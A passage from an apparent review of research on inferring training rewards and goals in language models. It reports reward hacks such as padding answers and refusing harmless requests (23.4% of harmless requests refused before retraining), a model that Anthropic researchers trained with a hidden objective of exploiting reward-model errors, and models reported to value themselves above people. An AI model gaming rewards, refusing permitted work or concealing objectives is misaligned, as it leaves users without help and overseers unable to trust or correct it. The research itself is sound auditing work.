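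### Recovering a known objective

Most attempts to recover a training objective work by sampling outputs from the two models and training a new reward to separate them, so they don't need the probabilities. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this on two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained each model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the model's behaviour.

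The recovered reward is one linear layer on top of a frozen language model. Each training pair has a non-toxic text from the model after reward training and a toxic text from the model before it. The loss pushes the non-toxic text's score above the toxic text's, with a heavier penalty when the order is wrong. This method is related to, but simpler than, the margin methods that Abbeel and Ng used for driving.

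The abstract gives an accuracy of up to 85%, while a figure in the paper gives 84.2% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. The error analysis on 250 toxic and 250 non-toxic test sentences suggests lower values. The overall accuracies in this table follow from the two rates beside them:

| Recovered reward | Toxic sentences recognised | Non-toxic sentences recognised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
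| 70M | 50.0% | 99.2% | 74.6% |
| 410M | 95.2% | 74.0% | 84.6% |
| 70M, failed reward training | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 410M, failed reward training | 18.4% | 97.6% | 58.0% |

These accuracies measure agreement with human labels. The more relevant test is agreement with the reward that trained the model, and the 410M version scored 72.0% on it. The failed 70M version, which classifies every sentence as non-toxic, scored 64.2% on the same test. So the best recovered reward beats a constant answer by about eight points, and it agrees with human labels more often than with the reward it was supposed to recover.

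The choice of examples helps to explain this. The rejected texts were toxic and the accepted ones weren't, so a layer that only learned to recognise insults would do well, whatever the model's training had rewarded. But in the last two rows of the table, where reward training had hardly changed the model, the recovered reward was nearly useless, which suggests that the method doesn't ignore the model altogether.

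Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train the original models again. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the 70M model's rate of toxic outputs fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the true reward. Little can be concluded from the 410M result, because even the true reward lowered that model's rate only from 23.7% to 22.2%. Across 60 rounds of training on the 70M model, eight versions of the reward classified sentences about equally well but assigned very different numbers. Some mostly penalised toxic text, and others mostly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety an advantage, since a developer can pick the version that suits the task, but it also leaves the usual ambiguity about what the model's objective was.

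### Narrowing down the reward

Two follow-up papers from the same group at Imperial College London try to reduce that ambiguity. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) focus on pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. They train a second linear layer on only these pairs, with a stricter margin, and add its output to that of the first. The method starts with clear errors and moves on to subtler ones. They report that the resulting rewards were better for detoxifying models than those from standard IRL and came close to the true reward.

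They also prove that the stricter margins shrink the set of rewards that fit the data. However, because the difficult pairs come from the original data, the new conditions don't exclude any ranking that already ordered every pair correctly and without ties. For example, suppose a reward ranks a difficult pair correctly, but only by 0.1, and the margin is 1. The stricter condition excludes this reward but accepts the same reward multiplied by ten, which ranks every text in the same order. Any practical benefit must therefore come from how the algorithm chooses among the remaining rewards.

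The other follow-up keeps a distribution over rewards, as Bayesian IRL does. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum $\theta \cdot \phi(y)$ of features of the text $y$, and that the probability of preferring the trained model's output $y^+$ to the original model's output $y^-$ is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,\theta \cdot (\phi(y^+) - \phi(y^-))}}$$

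Here α sets how consistent the preferences are. The method starts with a broad distribution over the weights θ and updates it in five rounds, each with new pairs. The tests covered seven models, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, that had been trained with a toxicity classifier to continue prompts with about 20 tokens.

The inferred reward identified the trained model's output in 75.2% of pairs for the 1B Llama model and 77.3% for the 8B model. On a second task, where the training reward was for helpfulness, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%. All four are well above the 50% expected from guessing, but the larger model was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate on helpfulness, which is harder to define than toxicity.

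Bou and colleagues present the narrowing of the distribution as evidence that the ambiguity shrinks. The log-determinant, a measure of the distribution's volume, fell from −196 after one round of inference to −897 after five. Because the one-billion-parameter Llama model represents text with 2,048 numbers, the variance of each weight fell by only about 29% on average. Accuracy on pairs didn't improve, going from 76.0% with one round to 75.2% with five. A Bayesian distribution gets narrower as data accumulate even if the true reward isn't among the candidates, so narrowing alone can't show that the inferred reward is right.

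A model trained on the first round's reward stopped writing toxic text but also stopped making sense, continuing one prompt with "Edit. And". When trained on the rewards from later rounds, the model wrote coherent sentences and became less toxic at about the same rate as under the true reward. A reward can therefore separate existing outputs fairly well but still favour nonsense when a model is trained to maximise it.

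An auditor can also use the distribution to detect unfamiliar text. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the inferred reward identified the affected outputs with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ordinary toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58. However, the variance of a weighted sum grows as the features move away from their average, so it would be high for almost any unusual text. High variance indicates that the reward may be unreliable for that text, but it doesn't show that the model has a hidden aim.

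### Looking for reward hacks

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, provide the strongest results on recovering a known reward. They trained Llama-2-7B with five different reward models, then tried to recover each reward from samples. For every prompt, a new network sees one answer from the trained model and four from the original model, and learns to pick out the first. It gives answer $i$ the probability

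$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(y_j)}}$$

This game recovers the probability ratio without computing it. Suppose there are two candidates, one six times as likely under the trained model as under the original, and the other twice as likely. The odds that the first came from the trained model are 3 to 1, so the best possible network scores it log 3 higher than the second. In general, the best scores equal the logarithm of the ratio plus a constant for each prompt. That logarithm is the training reward divided by β, again up to a constant for each prompt.

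The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The two rewards ranked answers the same way in 84% to 88% of comparisons. When Beigi and colleagues trained the original model on a recovered reward, GPT-4 as judge preferred its answers to those of the first trained model 46% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected from identical models. In a comparison of methods, this approach scored 48.1%, plain imitation of the trained model's answers 38.5% and the original model 18.2%. Direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model on the same pairs without producing a separate reward, scored slightly higher, at 49.6%.

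An advantage of a separate reward is that researchers can analyze its parts. Beigi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which is similar to the transcoders in the planning studies, to split each score into contributions from individual features. They gave the system examples of known reward hacks, such as padding answers or refusing harmless requests, and it marked features whose contribution on these examples was at least two standard deviations above normal. For padding, it found 22 such features, which responded to needless elaboration, restatement, caveats and lists.

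The total contribution of the marked features then served as a detector. In these scores, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Type of hack | Training reward as detector | Simple rule | IR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a deliberately flawed reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Padding answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Retraining with a penalty on the marked features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%, so the features do affect behaviour that matters. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each hack, so a classifier trained directly on those examples would have been a fairer comparison than the two methods in the table. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that needing examples limits the method's use against unanticipated hacks.

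### Goal, training signal or classifier

These methods recover different things. The reward read from a single model's probabilities measures how typical a text is, given the prompt. Li and colleagues inadvertently show this by giving one model four instructions, each describing the preferences of readers in a different field. The model's reward agreed with academic readers' choices 76.9% of the time under the instruction for academic readers, but only 30.4% of the time under the one for entertainment, when it usually scored the answers they had rejected higher. This sensitivity to the prompt is useful in a judge that has to follow instructions, but a goal of the network's own shouldn't reverse when someone edits the prompt.

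The toxicity audits recover something closer to a classifier, which predicts which of two texts came from the trained model. In the one case that allows a comparison, it fits human labels better than the training reward. *IR3* comes nearest to recovering a training signal, since its rewards rank answers much as the true rewards do and produce similar models. But its conditions were favourable. The researchers knew that one reward had caused the change, and they trained the models with the same objective that the recovery method assumes, so the behavioural model was nearly correct from the start.

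None of these results shows that the network contains the recovered reward or uses it to generate text. A model that had only learned a habit of avoiding rude words would produce the same samples, and every method here would assign it a reward. In the rhyme and article studies, researchers changed a representation inside the network and saw the output change. The retraining experiments instead test whether the recovered reward can shape a new model. A reward that accurately described the old model's habits would do that even if the old model didn't contain it.

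The tasks give a model little opportunity to show a goal. *The Alignment Auditor* and *Learning from Failures* treat a whole reply as one action, and the other two recovery experiments also score complete texts. An agent with a goal will take a step that is worse in the short term because of what it makes possible later, like the robot that goes right from A for the sake of C. A reply that counts as one action has no later step, so wanting an outcome can't be distinguished from favouring a kind of text.

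## Testing what goals a language-model agent has

An agent that walks through a maze or stacks blocks takes many steps, so its behaviour can provide more evidence of a goal than a single reply does. A researcher can also propose a goal and test it against that behaviour, which is easier than searching through every possible reward function. But the test can mislead, because an agent may reach an outcome by accident or lack the skill to achieve a goal it has.

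### How well a goal predicts the actions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of the agent's actions. One assumes that the agent pursues a proposed utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the other assumes that it acts at random. For a single decision among $n$ actions,

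$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's real policy, and $\pi_\beta$ is the softmax policy from the fork example, with Q-values calculated for $U$. For a series of decisions, we sum the terms.

Suppose a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. If $U$ is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best-fitting softmax policy also predicts 80%, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Predicting at random gives −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, and one that moves at random has an MEG of 0. MEG is a weight of evidence, so 24 decisions by the 80% mouse would typically favour the hypothesis that it seeks cheese over the hypothesis that it moves at random by about 100 to 1.

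Because β is fitted to the agent, doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged. β can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too. MacDermott and colleagues point out that changing the sign of the score for agents that do worse than chance would fix this.

If the agent's goal is unknown, the measure takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. Utility functions that reward the agent's own actions can fit any behaviour, so MacDermott and colleagues let utility depend only on outcomes, such as the square the agent reaches. For the same reason, they say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text wouldn't be very informative.

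The measure was tested on a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes pushed the agent towards it. The score fell as the agent's actions became more random. It also fell when the goal was enlarged from one square to as many as four, although the agent still acted optimally, because reaching a goal that is easy to reach by chance is weaker evidence of trying. When the utility function was instead chosen to fit the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal square, and the narrower goal of reaching that square fits its behaviour even better than the real goal does.

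### Ability and effort

A low MEG score can mean that the agent doesn't have the goal or that it is bad at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove the effect of ability by asking how much of its ability an agent uses. Their measure is

$$GD = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score at full ability} - \text{random score}}$$

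with each score averaged over many runs. If random towers average 15 cm, the agent's towers average 17 cm and its abilities would allow 18 cm, $GD$ is 2/3. An agent with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

The difficult part is estimating the score at full ability. In one task, the model was given three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. Averaging four measurements halves the error, so a model with the goal of building the tallest tower should measure each block repeatedly. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model just to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks with the highest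 estimates.

Other tasks asked for two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions, the environment replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. The researchers again tested the parts of the task separately, including thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and carrying one out.

Most of the eight models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating block heights was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

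The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and the order was mostly the same in a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This suggests the score reflects something general about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another objective. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained these models to keep their outputs short and finish tasks promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Their score covers only the goal in the prompt, so it can show that another objective competes with that goal but not which one. The models they tested predate spring 2025. The researchers also tried reasoning models but couldn't evaluate them systematically, because those models often made up the environment's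 responses.

### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) test an agent's behaviour and examine the network's internal representations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, a text drawing of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The mazes measured 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on each side, and the walls ranged from none to so many that no circular route remained. For each of the 30 combinations of size and wall density, the researchers generated ten mazes and ran the agent ten times in each. The whole maze was always visible, so the agent didn't have to explore or remember anything.

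A search program found the optimal moves for comparison. The percentage of the agent's moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% without walls to 66.6% with the most walls. The agent's choices also varied more on harder mazes.

This pattern fits an agent that is trying to reach the goal and finds some mazes difficult, but a habit such as preferring to move right could also help on some mazes. The researchers therefore mirrored each maze, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. The length of the best route stayed the same, but a fixed preference for one direction would lead somewhere else. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. The CoinRun agent, which had learned to run to the end of the level, would have failed such a test.

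In another set of mazes, a locked door blocked the route, and the agent fetched a key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the now-useless key in 17% of runs. Of its non-optimal moves, 75% went towards the key. But 97.2% of the agent's moves were optimal, so useless moves towards the key made up only about 2% of the total. Some wrong moves would also go towards the key by chance.

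In a third maze, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one passed through a useless key. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without the key. With about 100 runs of each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the instruction in the prompt doesn't always suppress this association. The key looks more like a distraction than a rival goal, since the agent still reached the goal square in 98.9% of the runs with a useless key and no door. But an observer who saw only the runs where it fetched the key could reasonably conclude that the agent wanted keys.

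### The map and the plan inside the network

The agent's wrong moves could mean that it didn't always aim for the goal, or that it had misread the maze. To distinguish these explanations, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. Each probe took the coordinates of one square and activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began its written reasoning, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. They also used activations from just after the reasoning.

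A small neural network used as a probe identified around 70% of squares correctly before reasoning, and up to 75.7% on grids of 11 by 11. A linear probe managed no more than about 39%, so the information is there but not in a simple form. The neural-network probe usually labelled the true goal square correctly, but it also labelled many nearby squares as the goal. When Arghal and colleagues took only the most likely square, it was the right one about 80% of the time on the smallest grids and at most 40% of the time on the largest. Even on the largest grids, the average error was less than two squares.

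They also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves. It predicted all ten at once, because a decoder that worked move by move could build a plausible route out of its own earlier guesses. The results before and after reasoning went in opposite directions:

| What the probe had to identify | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Type of each square | 75% | 60% |
| The goal square, when shown it | 83% | 56% |
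| The agent's next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

The decoder correctly predicted all of the first five moves 7.3% of the time from activations before reasoning, and all of the first seven 3.8% of the time. Activations after reasoning gave better predictions for up to four moves but worse ones for five or more. Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, or about 0.3% if it used the rule that an efficient route never doubles back. Both rates are far below 7.3%. Larger decoders didn't consistently do better, which suggests that the decoder wasn't solving the maze itself.

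Arghal and colleagues think reasoning reorganises the network's activity, shifting it from a broad picture of the maze towards choosing the next move. After the model has reasoned, the longer plan may also simply be in the written reasoning, where the model can reread it.

The researchers then calculated the best moves on the decoded map instead of the real one. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. The share was 88.4% in mazes with few walls and 37.4% in those with the most. A wrong move will sometimes be right on an inaccurate map by coincidence, so the lower figure is weak evidence, but the higher one supports the explanation that the agent was heading for the goal and had misjudged where things were. When the researchers accepted moves towards any of several likely positions, the decoded maps matched more of the agent's moves than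 the real maze did, partly because accepting more positions makes more moves count as correct.

These results show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing activations with those from a maze in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect on the agent's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced every layer at once, either where the model reads the maze or just before it outputs a move. The first replacement is nearly the same as giving the model a different maze, and the second is nearly the same as giving it a different answer. In the studies of planned words in text, probes could likewise decode rhymes that had no effect on the next line.

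### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

Researchers can use a maze to test whether a model pursues the goal in its prompt. To find out what a model prefers when nobody has given it a goal, they can ask it to choose between outcomes. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two events at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B".

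There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about the most informative ones and fitted a utility to each event. They assumed that the utility varies randomly around an average μ with a standard deviation σ, which makes the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x) - \mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma(x)^2 + \sigma(y)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time.

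A utility function fits a model's choices well only if they are consistent. No utility function can describe the preferences of a model that prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a book and a book to a parrot. If a model chose at random between the events in each pair, a quarter of all sets of three events would form such a cycle. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%, and the fitted utilities predicted choices better as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense, and report that some models valued themselves above people. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) builds on the same method and treats the result as a challenge to the view that a model's answers merely reflect its training data.

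Consistency alone doesn't refute that view. Most people who write about such things would rather receive a parrot than break a leg, and break a leg than lose a child, so a model that had learned to predict their opinions accurately would rarely express cyclic preferences. The choices are also statements, since answering "A" doesn't bring event A about. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this by calling them stated preferences.

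A more practical criticism is that the answers depend on how the researcher asks. Mazeika and colleagues accept that judgements vary with framing, so they presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Suppose a model chooses the parrot 90% of the time when it comes first but only 40% of the time when it comes second. The combined figure is 65%, which looks like a mild preference for parrots, although the model's choice reverses with the order. A model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all the options. Swapping the order balances out this bias but doesn't show that the model has a stable preference, and it doesn't address the wording of the question or the lack of a "neither" option.

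Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, look at how models balance competing aims. They used a test in which someone has baked a cake and asks for an opinion, and the speaker thinks it deserves, say, one star out of five. The model chooses among eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". A formula developed for human politeness gives each reply $u$ a total utility of

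$$U(u) = \omega_{inf}\,U_{inf}(u) + \omega_{soc}\,U_{soc}(u) + \omega_{pre}\,U_{pre}(u)$$

The first term is high if the reply conveys the true rating, the second if it makes the listener feel good, and the third if it makes the speaker seem to have the intended balance of honesty and kindness. The probability of each reply is given by a softmax of this total, and the researchers estimate the weights ω from a model's choices. In the original human study, people who wanted to be both honest and kind about a bad cake tended to choose indirect replies such as "not amazing".

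Models with some reasoning gave more weight to information and less to kindness. Instructions to be informative or kind changed the weights in the expected direction, and by more than they did for people. When the researchers trained open models on human or synthetic preferences, most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the preference data or the training method.

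The formula predicted new choices with about half the error of randomly chosen weights, but random weights are a weak baseline. In one version of the test, the model has to say what another speaker would most likely reply, which is a question about people rather than the model's own goals. Murthy and colleagues also used versions in which the model itself is the speaker, but the weights change so much with the prompt that they describe how the model plays a role at least as much as what it wants.

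### Searching for a planted objective

Nobody knows the correct utilities for a language model, so researchers cannot check whether a fitted set is right. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by training an objective into a model and asking others to find it. They first trained the model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. One document, for example, claimed that reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. The model also began to exploit errors it had only read about, so it had apparently learned the general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly.

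Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and they found the objective using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

Because the objective was planted, someone can tell the auditors whether they have identified it correctly. In an ordinary model, a goal that auditors find may only be a plausible explanation of the model's behaviour. The experiments that recovered known training rewards could also be checked against a known answer, although their researchers knew what they were looking for. The audit also tests whole methods of investigation, including the auditors' judgement about which odd behaviour to follow up.

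Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. The planted objective also left unusually clear traces, because the training data included documents that described the errors outright. Training data would probably not contain such descriptions of a goal that a model had picked up by accident.

### Is there a fact about what the goal is?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model might fit just as well.

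Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections are technical. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that searches for it and one that wanders about both get a MEG score of zero. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random behaviour reaches the black hole as reliably as any other. They accept that measuring ability separately, as Everitt and colleagues do, could help with such cases.

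Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. Every description of a goal has a more specific version, and researchers can't list them all. In MacDermott and colleagues' grid experiment, for example, the agent's behaviour fitted "reach the nearest goal square" better than its actual goal.

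Researchers can distinguish between the descriptions that matter in practice by changing the situation, for example by offering the mouse bread instead of cheese. Marks and colleagues similarly checked whether their model exploited errors that its training had never rewarded. A model that had only learned a list of tricks would not have exploited them. These tests leave finer distinctions open, as past behaviour always does, but an engineer may not need to settle them.

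Other agents make the problem worse. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may walk away from it as a bluff, so the observer has to work out what each mouse expects the other to do. Rajcic and Søgaard say this calculation quickly becomes intractable, and that the usual simplifications rule out much of what agents might intend.

They also doubt that looking inside the network helps. Different networks, or different parts of one network, can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so a probe trained on one may fail on another. A goal may also depend on facts outside the agent. For example, a mouse that has learned to seek yellow things finds cheese only because cheese is yellow where it lives.

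To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained a probe to identify a network's task from its weights. The probe did no better than chance. This doesn't show, as they conclude, that goals aren't directly encoded in networks. Running a network on examples of both tasks would reveal which one it had learned, so its weights must contain that information even though the probe failed to find it. Sorting points into two classes is also not a goal in the sense of an outcome that an agent acts to bring about.

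Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching agents in realistic simulations instead, and looking for features such as persistence without assuming that the agent contains a goal. They concede that such simulations may become outdated as people find new uses for agents, and that current measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

Internal evidence can help to distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of the goal, which is an advantage over any amount of watching. When an agent walks past the goal square, it has probably made a mistake if its internal map puts the goal further on. If the map shows the goal in the right place, the agent was probably aiming for something else. Arghal and colleagues make this argument, and their results for mazes with few walls fit it. The argument depends on the agent steering by the map that the probe decodes, which their interventions haven't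 yet shown.
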